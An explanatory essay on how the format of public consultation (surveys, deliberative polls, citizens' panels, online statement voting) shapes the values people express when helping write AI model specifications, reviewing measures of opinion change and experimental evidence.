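# How discussion format changes the values people express when they help write rules for AI

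## Asking the public to write rules for AI, and the formats used

Companies that build large AI models write specifications, which are documents describing how they want those models to behave. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its specification for the models behind ChatGPT the Model Spec. Employees write most of the text, but AI companies have begun to ask the public what it should contain, through surveys, online voting on short statements, and moderated discussion in small groups.

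A format is the structure of a public input process: who meets, who speaks when, in what medium and for how long, and what rule the organizers use to reach a result. Researchers have studied whether the choice of format changes the values people express, and by how much, mostly on political and health questions. There is much less research on AI rules, and it is newer.

### What a specification contains and why companies consult on it

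Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should say plainly that it is wrong. The rule on euthanasia is also only a default, which users and developers can override, unlike hard rules such as the ban on praising violent extremism. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

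Anthropic's rule is similar to OpenAI's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do, and to try to represent several perspectives where people lack a moral consensus. OpenAI's rule plainly covers a user who asks the model outright what it thinks, but the word "unsolicited" makes it less clear whether Anthropic's does. Members of the public who help write such a rule often choose between wordings that differ by about this much.

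A specification reaches the model through training. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), developers usually pretrain a model on a large amount of data, from which it learns statistical patterns, and then finetune it so that its answers follow human preferences and principles even where a different answer would be the most probable continuation. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. According to its January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to generate training material: conversations in which the document might be relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies. For the euthanasia question, Claude might draft several replies and rank one that lays out the arguments on each side above one that campaigns for legalization. Training then makes later versions of the model more likely to produce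 replies like the higher-ranked ones. OpenAI writes its document mainly for human readers and uses different training techniques for different parts of it, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Both companies concede that their models do not always comply with these documents.

OpenAI justifies asking outsiders by arguing that a capable model can often manage without detailed rules in mathematics, but that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company holds that no single person or institution should make those choices for everyone. It adds that defaults are powerful even where users can personalize a model, and that it wants to make the way it shapes model behavior more legitimate. Caputo makes a similar argument from legal theory. Rule-writers use ordinary language to govern cases that nobody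 foresaw, and when the words do not settle a case, a decision-maker falls back on values, which raises the question of whose values to use.

None of this shows that the public is the right group of outsiders to consult. Anthropic sought comments from external experts on its 2026 constitution, and says it will probably turn to fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology for later versions. A philosopher can find the flaw in an argument for neutrality, but to learn how people with a dying parent would take a neutral answer, a company has to ask a wider range of people. Their answers can change the rules. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits public input with several of the improvements it made to the Model Spec in September 2025.

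### The formats

In an individual survey, participants answer without talking to each other. The result is a distribution of answers, sometimes with written reasons. For example, in OpenAI's 2025 survey, about 1,000 people ranked four possible replies to the same prompt and explained their choices.

In a moderated small mixed group, perhaps six to twelve people who start with differing views discuss a question with each other, while a moderator allocates speaking turns and keeps them on topic. Organizers may collect a summary of the discussion, a joint recommendation, or a questionnaire that each member fills in afterwards, and these can support different conclusions.

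The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll, which surveys people before and after they take part in such groups. Organizers survey a random sample and give participants balanced briefing material. Participants then talk in moderated small groups, put questions to a panel of experts, and answer the original survey questions again. They answer individually both times and make no joint decision.

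A citizens' panel produces a joint text. Organizers choose members by lottery, usually so that the panel resembles the population in age, gender and education. The members spend several days hearing from experts, debating and drafting recommendations, which they often vote on. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies have been held worldwide, for governments, schools, museums, banks and pension funds.

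In a fishbowl, a few people talk in an inner circle while everyone else sits around them and listens. The seats often rotate, so a listener who wants to speak can take an empty chair or replace someone. The format produces a conversation that the whole room has heard, but it has no rule for making decisions, so organizers have to add one.

In asynchronous statement voting, participants go online at different times, write short statements and vote on those of others. The result is a list of statements with the support each received. The best-known example is the open-source tool Polis. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a regular international exercise called Global Dialogues. The ninth round combined a survey with this kind of voting and had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The nonprofit warns readers not to treat the results as a nationally representative poll.

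Small mixed groups, Deliberative Polls and citizens' panels aim for deliberation, meaning discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence for and against the options. A survey or an online vote can present reasons too, but participants don't have to respond to those reasons.

### Four routes from format to result

A format can change the answer to the euthanasia question by changing who takes part, what they hear, what they are willing to say, or how the organizers turn contributions into a rule.

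Who takes part can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the public uses chatbots heavily, and that 60% of these heavy users want a chatbot to give its own view when asked, compared with 30% of everyone else. Across the whole public, 39% then want the chatbot to give its view, so neutrality wins. In an open online vote where heavy users make up 80% of voters, support for giving a view rises to 54%. A citizens' panel that takes up three weekends may underrepresent different people, because those with small children or weekend shifts will find it harder to come.

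Using AI to run a deliberation can make people less willing to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Some respondents read about a deliberation in which AI carried out tasks such as moderating, and others read about one in which humans did. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part, and the gap was wider among people who saw AI as risky. The experiment concerned deliberation in general, and it measured stated willingness, not attendance. The finding is still a concern for a company that wants to use an AI moderator to consult the public about AI, because the people with the most doubts about AI may be the most likely to decline.

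The format also affects what participants hear. A person who answers a survey alone sees only a prompt and some replies, and may well prefer the reply that gives a frank opinion on euthanasia because it reads better. In a group, the same person might hear a hospice nurse describe patients who feel they are a burden to their families, or hear someone point out that one model would be giving the same opinion to millions of people. OpenAI acknowledges that participants in its own survey judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that the study was not designed to bring in wider social risks such as large-scale political persuasion.

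The gap matters because a rule applies to everyone who will ever send that message. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them. For euthanasia, those users would include students writing essays, legislators, people with a terminal diagnosis and relatives worn out by caring. Someone filling in a survey has to imagine these people unaided, while a mixed group of ten may include one or two of them. That is an argument for discussion, but a group that happens to include one eloquent relative and no patient will hear a vivid account of only half the matter.

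Format can also affect what people are willing to say. A devout participant who thinks a chatbot should speak up for the sanctity of life may readily type that into an anonymous form, but keep quiet beside a stranger who has just described a parent's assisted death. A fishbowl discussion adds an audience. The euthanasia question may be especially open to this kind of pressure, because saying "the chatbot should present both sides" offends nobody and doesn't reveal the speaker's own position. If so, live discussion in mixed groups would produce more support for neutrality than people privately feel, but this is a conjecture about the example.

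Last, somebody has to turn contributions into a rule, and the method they use can change the rule even if nobody's views change. Suppose that, of 100 participants, 45 want the chatbot never to give a view, 30 want it to give one only when the user asks, and 25 want it to give one whenever the subject comes up. If each person has one vote and the largest group wins, the rule is "never". But the 25 would presumably prefer a view on request to no view at all, so in a two-way vote "only when asked" beats "never" by 55 to 45. It also beats "whenever the subject comes up", by 75 to 25. If the organizers require unanimity, they get either no rule or one vague enough for all 100 to accept.

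The company does its own editing after the vote. OpenAI's participants ranked replies to particular prompts, and researchers and a reasoning model inferred general rules from those rankings. A participant who ranked the neutral reply on euthanasia first may have wanted neutrality on all moral questions, or only on questions of life and death, or may simply have found that reply better written. OpenAI calls this kind of inference "not an exact science" and did not take the final proposals back to the participants. An internal review then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside.

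Real formats differ in several of these respects at once. If a citizens' panel recommends neutrality and an online vote rejects it, the panel members may have been different kinds of people from the online voters, may have heard the nurse, may have been polite, or may have voted under another rule. A designer who wants to fix the process has to find out which of these explains the result, because selecting members by a fairer lottery would not stop politeness from affecting what they say.

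### Changed words and changed minds

A shift in what people say during a discussion can be a changed expression, where someone answers differently in front of others but still thinks the same as before, or a changed view, which the person still holds in private afterwards.

Suppose ten people fill in a private questionnaire, and six want the chatbot to give its opinion when a user asks for it, while four prefer neutrality. They then talk for two hours, and by the end nine of them are arguing for neutrality. We can't tell from a transcript whether they changed their minds. If eight of them choose neutrality in a private ballot the next day, the discussion changed people's views, but if only four do, it changed only what they said aloud.

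A specification writer needs to know whether the discussion changed people's values or only what they expressed, first because people mostly use chatbots alone. Someone who gave way in a room full of strangers will encounter the rule in private, for example when asking about a sick father. A rule that rests only on changed expression is likely to lose support in private use, and a company that has announced public backing for it will have made a false claim.

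The reasons for a rule matter as well as the rule. Anthropic explains its rules to the model at length because it believes a model generalizes better from reasons than from bare commands. Askell and colleagues warn that training on even a narrow behavior can have broad effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. People whose views have changed can usually say what changed them, and the writer can include that reason in the document. People who only went along have no such reason to give, so the writer will supply one. The document might then cite respect for users' autonomy when people actually agreed because they wanted to avoid an argument.

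Private answers are not necessarily a better guide than public ones. Rules for a public product affect many people, so there is a case for counting only the preferences that participants will defend in front of others who have to live with the result. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that speakers who have to present their demands as fair may end up making fairer demands. By this argument, the discussion has served its purpose if a participant who wants the chatbot to promote one church's teaching on euthanasia drops that demand in a group with mixed beliefs. The argument is weaker when a participant has a good reason but stays silent because they lack the confidence or standing to give it. The two cases look the same in a transcript, so organizers who plan to rely on what people say in a group still need to ask them again in private.

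## How to measure whether a discussion changed people's answers

To measure whether a discussion changed people's views, organizers ask participants the same questions in private before and after it. For AI rules, participants might rate the statement "a chatbot should give its own view on a moral question when a user asks for it" from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Comparing the two averages isn't enough, because the average can stay at 5 while half the participants change their minds, or rise by a point because a few confident people persuaded the rest.

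### Four measures of change

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, defined three measures for one discussion group answering one question. Homogenization is the fall in the spread of views:

homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a member's rating and the group's average. The result is positive if members' ratings ended closer together and negative if they ended further apart.

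Polarization is the change in the group's average, signed by the side on which the group began:

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

Here "side" is +1 if the group's average began above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it began below. A group that goes from 6 to 7 scores +1, and so does a group that goes from 4 to 3, because both moved further in the direction they already leaned. A group that goes from 6 to 5 scores −1, which is moderation. A group that starts exactly at the midpoint has no score, since neither extreme is nearer. A group that swings from 6 to 1 also counts as moderating, even though it ends up more extreme than it began.

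Domination is the same change in the average, signed by where the socially advantaged members stood:

domination = (average after − average before) × advantage

"Advantage" is +1 if the advantaged members began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it. Luskin and colleagues counted men and people with above-median education or income as advantaged. Suppose a group's average rises from 6 to 6.5. If its better-educated members began at 7, domination is +0.5, and if they began at 5, it is −0.5. Polarization is +0.5 either way. Domination measures where opinions end up, not who talked most, so organizers have to record speaking time separately.

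Two groups can have identical scores on all of these even though different people moved. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore added a measure of opinion mixing, Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of participants and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before also gave the higher rating afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

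τ is 1 if every pair of people keeps the same order after the discussion, and 0 if as many pairs reverse as keep their order. It is still 1 if everyone's rating rises by a point or moves halfway to the average. Many people share a rating on a scale from 0 to 10, so Goyal and colleagues broke ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's ratings, using the same number for that person before and after the discussion.

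Suppose five people rate the statement about chatbots, and their discussion ends in one of two ways.

| Person | Before | After an even squeeze | After a reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Dev | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Eva | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

In both cases the average stays at 5 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, so homogenization is 1. Polarization is undefined because the group began at the midpoint, and domination is zero because the average did not move. Only τ differs between the two outcomes. In the even squeeze, all ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the reshuffle, six pairs keep their order and four reverse (Ana overtakes Ben and Dev, and Chloe overtakes Dev and Eva), so τ is (6 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.2.

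We would expect the even squeeze if everyone compromised a little to reach agreement. A general pull towards the middle does not explain the reshuffle, because Chloe started in the middle and moved away from it. Some of the people in the reshuffle probably reconsidered the question.

Neither inference is reliable on its own, though. People who all learn the same fact may change their answers together for a good reason. If shy members give way and confident ones don't, the order changes without anyone reconsidering. Careless answers on the second questionnaire will also lower τ.

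Organizers can also miss conformity within discussion groups if they measure spread only across the whole event. Suppose two groups both start with answers of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and that everyone in one group ends at 3 and everyone in the other at 7. Each group now agrees completely, but the standard deviation across all ten people is 2 both before and after the discussion.

### Why organizers need a control group

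People change their answers even without a discussion. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, part of research on how AI systems learn moral preferences, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They answered in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the questions came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used the same approach earlier with fewer people in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking about kidneys ten times over two weeks and varying only the order of presentation.

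Rules for chatbots also involve hard trade-offs, and most people have thought about them less than about healthcare. If a tenth of participants switch sides after a discussion, just as many might have switched without it.

Some of this instability follows a pattern that looks like influence. Suppose a person's settled view is about 7, but they answer 9 on the first survey because a chatbot had dodged their question that morning. Their next answer will probably be nearer 7, whether or not they attend a discussion. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, warned that well-known studies of social conformity had not fully controlled for this drift of extreme scores towards the average. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, tested one widely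 used conformity experiment with a control group. They confirmed that the drift had inflated the effect, but found that only social influence could explain the rest.

Regression to the mean should not shrink the overall spread of answers, because when one person who gave an unusually high 9 returns to their usual 7, someone else who gave a 7 moves up to a 9. But it does make people who first gave extreme answers appear to soften their views, and organizers may mistakenly credit the discussion for that change.

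The remedy is to give the same two surveys to similar people who do not attend, and to subtract their change:

effect = (participants' change) − (controls' change)

A difference in differences subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change. If support for a rule rises by 0.8 points among participants and by 0.3 among controls, the event accounts for 0.5 points. Organizers compare the participants' τ with the controls' τ instead of with 1.

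The meaning of the effect depends on what the controls received. If they only answered surveys, the effect includes everything else that participants went through, including the reading. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018) describes a design that isolates the discussion. Some participants discussed whether a university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno. In their groups, people working for the researchers argued set positions. The controls read the same information and a summary of the same arguments, but met nobody. The difference between the two conditions therefore comes from being with other people rather than from the facts.

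### Deliberative Polls on political questions

Luskin and colleagues applied their three measures to 21 Deliberative Polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, on topics such as crime, healthcare, the monarchy and electricity supply. None of the polls was about AI. They included 372 small groups, averaging about 15 people each. Counting each group once for every issue it answered questions on gives 2,601 cases. The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 in the table below equals a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

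| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by those with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by those with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Groups converged slightly more often than they spread out, and moderated slightly more often than they polarized. The individual cases also cluster near zero, so the averages aren't the result of many strong distortions cancelling each other out.

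Participants did change their opinions. The average participant moved by 0.203, or about two points out of ten, and the average group mean moved by 0.092. Luskin and colleagues compare this to a survey with five possible answers in which 64% of people change theirs, 40% in one direction and 24% in the other. They argue that if a wish for approval had driven so much movement, it would have produced clear homogenization, polarization and domination. Since it did not, they conclude that participants were largely weighing the arguments.

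The results are good evidence against strong and regular conformity in this format, but weaker evidence that arguments changed people's answers. The analysis compares participants only with their own earlier answers and has no control group. The figures for total movement ignore the direction of each change, so random variation in answers adds to them instead of cancelling out. Random variation could also produce some of the smaller patterns. For example, women moved 0.027 towards men's starting average, and men moved 0.033 towards women's. But in small groups, part of the initial gap between men and women is chance, so the gap would narrow on a second survey even without a discussion.

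James Fishkin, one of the four authors, devised the Deliberative Poll. His involvement is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but a reader should give them more weight than the favorable interpretation.

Luskin and colleagues warn against extending the result to other formats, which they say may do worse for three reasons. First, a group told to reach a decision or consensus has to converge, so some homogenization follows from the task. Second, shows of hands and other public statements of position during the discussion put pressure on undecided participants, whereas Deliberative Polls discourage them and use confidential questionnaires. Third, many organizers neither select participants nor assign them to groups at random, so their groups are less varied and hear a narrower range of arguments. Luskin and colleagues offer these as likely explanations, but they cannot test them because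 their data come from a single format.

### The Meta forums on chatbots and the metaverse

Two large Deliberative Polls on technology had control groups. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. Participants met by video in small groups with an automated moderator. A similar forum in 2022, on bullying and safety in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces), drew more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries.

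Goyal and colleagues compared participants with controls on 44 questions about generative AI and 71 about the metaverse. Besides τ, they calculated two further quantities for each question. One is the percentage change in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, across all participants in the event. The other captures how far people with extreme ratings moved back towards the average:

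mean reversion = −(correlation between a person's first rating and their change)

If everyone answered both surveys at random, mean reversion would still be high, at about 0.71, so the figure is meaningless without controls.

| Median across questions, unless stated | AI: participants | AI: controls | Metaverse: participants | Metaverse: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
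| Change in variance | −9.3% | −5.8% | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| Number of questions on which variance rose | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 |
| Mean reversion | 0.564 | 0.526 | 0.591 | 0.582 |

Opinion mixing is the most consistent result. Participants had a lower τ than controls on 41 of the 44 AI questions and 69 of the 71 metaverse questions, but the difference is small. On the AI questions, the participants' τ of 0.327 means that about 34 of every 100 pairs reversed their order, counting broken ties, and the controls' τ of 0.385 means that about 31 did. The controls, who only answered a survey twice, therefore showed nearly as much reordering as the participants. Without a control group, an organizer might have credited all of the participants' reordering to the forum.

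Changes in variance depended on the topic. Participants converged more than controls did on the AI questions. The variance of their answers fell by more than 10% on 20 of the 44 questions, compared with 6 of 44 for controls. On the metaverse questions, participants typically converged less than controls, and they ended further apart than they began on more than a third of the questions. Participants with extreme views moderated them slightly more than controls did on the AI questions and barely more on the metaverse questions.

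The controls' own convergence suggests that some of the slight convergence in the older political polls would have happened without any discussion. A fall in variance of 6% or 7% is a fall in standard deviation of about 3%. For a group whose standard deviation starts at 0.245, the figure Luskin and colleagues use in an illustration, that is a fall of between 0.007 and 0.009, more than half of the average homogenization they found. The comparison is rough because it sets whole samples beside small groups, and questions about chatbots beside questions about the monarchy.

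Average opinions on chatbots also moved. Chang and colleagues found statistically significant difference-in-differences results for seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. With about 36 proposals per country, chance alone would produce about two significant results in each. The largest shift in each country was about one point out of ten. The proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot may use past conversations without telling the user.

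These are effects of the whole event, not of discussion alone, because the controls received no briefing material and saw no experts. Participants might have changed just as much if they had read the briefing at home and never met. The comparison is also less reliable than a fully randomized one. The organizers divided interested people into an invited group and a control group, but only 38.9% of those invited took part, while 73.8% of the controls finished. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds about them. In Germany, participants and controls differed on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began, although they leaned the same way on each.

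Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that participants genuinely reconsidered. That is plausible, since conformity would more naturally have brought opinions closer together while keeping them in the same order. However, the group has a stake in the finding, because co-author Ashish Goel leads the team that built the discussion platform with Fishkin's lab.

### Whether views after deliberation should be the standard

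All of these measures describe how opinions moved, but none can show whether people ended up with better ones. Judging that requires a standard for where people ought to end up. Luskin and colleagues call this standard the full-consideration attitude, the view a person would hold with unlimited information and time to reflect. By definition, it is the view that best fits the person's own values and interests. On this account, a discussion refines opinion if it moves people towards their full-consideration attitudes and distorts it if it moves them away.

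*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the Stanford platform and states its aim as finding out what people would think if they could consider a topic under good conditions. Nobody can observe those hypothetical views, so the case for trusting the views people express after deliberation has to rest on the process. Participants have read arguments on both sides and talked to people who disagree with them, and nobody has asked them to reach a consensus. A company writing a specification could reasonably prefer their answers to the first reactions of people who had never considered the question.

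Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, turned this argument into a test of chatbots. They took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls, 36 from the 2023 Meta forum on AI and 29 on politics, and used the opinion shifts in those polls as the standard for comparison. They then had 4,088 people in the United States talk to one of six AI models, either about a set of these proposals or, as a control, about travel. Conversations about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, for both the political and the AI proposals. Opinion changes after the travel conversations showed no such link to the polls.

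Unlike the averages, the spread of opinion moved in opposite directions in the two formats. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 points in the original polls but rose after the chatbot conversations, by 0.11 on political questions and 0.10 on AI questions. The rise was not clearly larger than the change among controls (p = 0.07). Even so, a chatbot conversation and a Deliberative Poll can move the average in the same direction and still leave a population with different amounts of disagreement, so a company that looked only at averages would treat the two formats as interchangeable.

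Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their measure. Nobody can choose the briefing material from a neutral position. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. Poll results also go out of date, especially on AI. They add that a chatbot might sometimes influence people for the better by moving them in the opposite direction from a poll, for instance by giving them a fact that the poll's participants never heard.

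For AI rules, the briefing is the most serious of these problems, because a company that consults the public about its own products has an interest in the answer. An advisory committee vetted the material for the Meta forum, which helps. But if a briefing were slanted, it might shift every group in the same direction. Homogenization, polarization and domination could all stay near zero, and the comparison with controls would count the slant's influence as an effect of deliberation.

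The standard is also very hard to fail, because Chang and colleagues count unchanged opinions as considered judgments too, on the grounds that participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. If changed and unchanged answers both qualify, the endorsement rests entirely on the process, and its value depends on how well the organizers ran that process.

Keswani and colleagues met the same difficulty in a study without any discussion. Some participants relied on fewer considerations in later sessions. They may have been working out what they really cared about, or they may have been tired, and the researchers could not tell which from the participants' choices alone. An AI system should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

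Another reason not to use the Deliberative Poll as the standard for comparing formats is that it is one of the formats being compared. A fishbowl or an online vote that gave a different answer would be judged worse by definition. A fairer comparison would use evidence that doesn't favor any format in advance, such as whether participants know more than they did before, whether they can explain the rule they now prefer, and whether they still prefer it some weeks later.

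## Experiments that compare whole formats

A control group can show that a Deliberative Poll changed people's answers, but not whether a citizens' panel or an online discussion would have changed them differently. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to different formats and ask them all the same questions. A large trial of this kind was about healthcare. A newer experiment was about AI policy, though its participants talked to AI systems and never to each other.

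### Four formats in a US health trial

In 2012 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, funded a trial of four discussion formats. Participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,338 people in four parts of the country. Of these, 961 joined a discussion and 377 only read the background material that everyone received.

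| Format | Planned group size | Hours | Medium | Experts | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour session | 12 | 2 | In person | None | 1 |
| Two meetings and a forum | 12 | 6, over a week | In person, with an online text forum in between | Two, on the forum | 2 |
| Online Deliberative Poll | 12 | 5, in four weekly sessions | Live voice, online | Three, in recorded answers | 1 |
| Citizens' panel | 24–30 | 20, over three days | In person | Seven, mostly live | 5 |
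| Reading only | – | 1 | Written material at home | None | – |

Before and after, participants answered seven factual questions and rated a series of statements from 1 to 5. The statements measured attitudes, three of which concerned medical evidence: whether it is important to know the evidence when choosing a treatment, whether research should count for more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, and whether evidence should come before preferences.

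The knowledge column in the next table gives the rise in the percentage of correct answers. The other columns show how much further each format moved people than reading did, in points on the five-point scale, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the reading group.

| Format | Knowledge | Important to know the evidence | Research over doctor's knowledge of patient | Evidence over preferences |
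|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 8.1 | – | – | – |
| Two-hour session | 12.5* | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.19* (0.08) | 0.00 (0.06) |
| Two meetings and a forum | 11.6 | 0.11* (0.05) | 0.22* (0.07) | 0.10 (0.06) |
| Online Deliberative Poll | 10.7 | 0.14* (0.05) | 0.05 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.05) |
| Citizens' panel | 17.2* | 0.27* (0.07) | 0.17 (0.11) | 0.23* (0.09) |

Reading alone produced a large part of the gain in knowledge but hardly changed attitudes. Carman and colleagues suggest that the hardest attitude to change is whether evidence should outweigh the patient's wishes. Someone can accept that evidence matters, or even that it matters more than a doctor's impression of the patient, and still think the patient's wishes come first. Only the 20-hour panel changed this attitude significantly.

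The trial does not show that people need 20 hours to reconsider a value they hold firmly. The paper tests each format against reading and leaves comparisons between formats to a separate 2014 report for the agency. A significant result for one format and a nonsignificant result for another do not show that the two differ. On the question of research versus the doctor's knowledge, the two-hour session had a significant effect of 0.19 and the panel had a nonsignificant effect of 0.17. The panel's estimate is less certain because only 96 of its members answered both surveys, compared with about 270 people from the two-hour sessions.

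The published standard errors allow a rough check of whether the differences between formats could be chance. On evidence against preferences, the panel's effect is 0.23 points larger than that of the two-hour session. This difference is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it just passes the usual threshold for significance. The panel's effect is only 0.13 points larger than that of the two meetings and a forum, which could easily be chance.

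Even the larger gap is uncertain. Attendance figures in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015) imply that there were only four panels of about 24 people each. Carman and colleagues treated members' answers as independent because people in the same group answered only slightly more alike than people in different groups (the correlation was mostly below 0.02). But in groups of 24, a correlation of 0.02 raises the standard error by about a fifth, which would be enough to make the difference between the panel and the two-hour session inconclusive.

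The assignment was not fully random across formats either. Few people can promise to attend whichever of four events they are given when one lasts 20 hours, so the researchers accepted anyone willing to attend at least two, then randomly assigned each person to one of the formats they had agreed to. Everyone on a panel was therefore willing to give up 20 hours, while some people in the two-hour sessions were not. The comparison with reading has a smaller flaw, because some late recruits went straight into the reading group. The researchers used weights to correct for differences in income, insurance and ethnicity.

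The formats also differed in several ways at once. The panel had more time, people, experts and material than the two-hour session, and the material may matter most. Every group discussed a case about choosing between a distant hospital with better results and a local one. According to Carman and colleagues, following the evidence in that case would have harmed the community in some ways, while in the other four cases it would clearly have improved the community's health. The panels discussed all four of those cases, the groups with two meetings discussed one, and the other two formats discussed none. The effect on the hardest attitude followed the same order, at 0.23 for the panels, 0.10 for the groups with two meetings and zero for the other two formats.

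The formats also follow that order in hours of discussion, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a longer discussion from the effect of a more one-sided set of examples. An AI company could easily create the same problem. If a long process covered five prompts on which neutral answers served users well, and a short one covered only euthanasia, more support for neutrality in the long process would be weak evidence about the value of extra time.

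None of the formats significantly changed opinions on the three questions about hospitals, even though every group had discussed that case. One was whether insurers should require children who need heart surgery to go to hospitals that perform many such operations. Some participants put clinical results first, while others cared more about personal, respectful treatment or how the town would be affected if its hospital lost business. Carman and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the case, though opposite changes may also have cancelled out in the averages. Like the hospital case, many AI rules have good arguments on each side, so a company should not expect a longer discussion to push average opinion in one direction.

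The ratings could not record everything in the groups' conversations. *Understanding an informed public's views on the role of evidence*, which pools all 76 discussion groups, reports that participants thought evidence essential to good care but believed that personal choice or a doctor's judgment could override it. They found evidence that a treatment causes harm more compelling than evidence that it works. A specification writer would find these conditions more useful than a shift of 0.23 points, because they suggest where a rule needs exceptions. To find out whether format affects these conditions, researchers would have to compare the reasons people give in each format as well as their ratings.

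### Meeting online or in person

Moving a discussion online can change several things at once. In *Online Deliberation Design*, Davies and Chandler (2013) treat the medium and the participants' separation in place and time as distinct design choices. A live video call separates people only in place, while a text forum usually separates them in time as well.

In the health trial, the two most comparable formats are the Online Deliberative Poll, which used live voice, and the two in-person meetings with a forum. They took five and six hours, respectively. The estimated effects on knowledge and on two of the three attitudes were larger for the in-person format, while the effect on the third attitude was larger online. The widest gap, on relying on research versus the doctor's knowledge, was 0.17 points. That is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

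If the gap is real, distance may still not be the cause. Showers and colleagues, who used the trial's transcripts to study how evenly people spoke, note that students ran the online groups with minimal facilitation, whereas moderators were active in the in-person meetings. Online sessions also had lower average attendance (9.5 people, compared with 11.8 in person). Moderation and attendance are part of a meeting's format, so two online meetings can differ in format even if they use the same software.

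*Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, compares a more closely matched pair of events. In the winter of 2002–03, one national random sample of Americans discussed foreign policy online over about a month, and another met in person in mid-January. Both samples read the same briefing, answered nearly identical questionnaires and took the final survey in the same week. The researchers expected the online discussions to have similar but smaller effects. The comparison still cannot fully isolate the effect of the medium, because the discussions also differed in length and spacing, and people who will join a month of online sessions may differ from people who will travel to a meeting.

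Surveys of people who chose their own setting are even weaker evidence. *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* compares Americans who reported having deliberated online, in person or both. It finds tentative differences between the two settings, but people who argue about politics online may already have held different views, and wanted different things from the discussion, than people who do so in person.

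None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using text instead of video, so a company has no reliable estimate for a choice it is likely to face. Typing might help the devout participant who would keep quiet about euthanasia in front of strangers, but it might also remove the tone of voice that makes the nurse's account persuasive. These effects could shift average opinion in opposite directions, so the company would have to test both formats on its own question.

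### Speaking for oneself or through an AI agent

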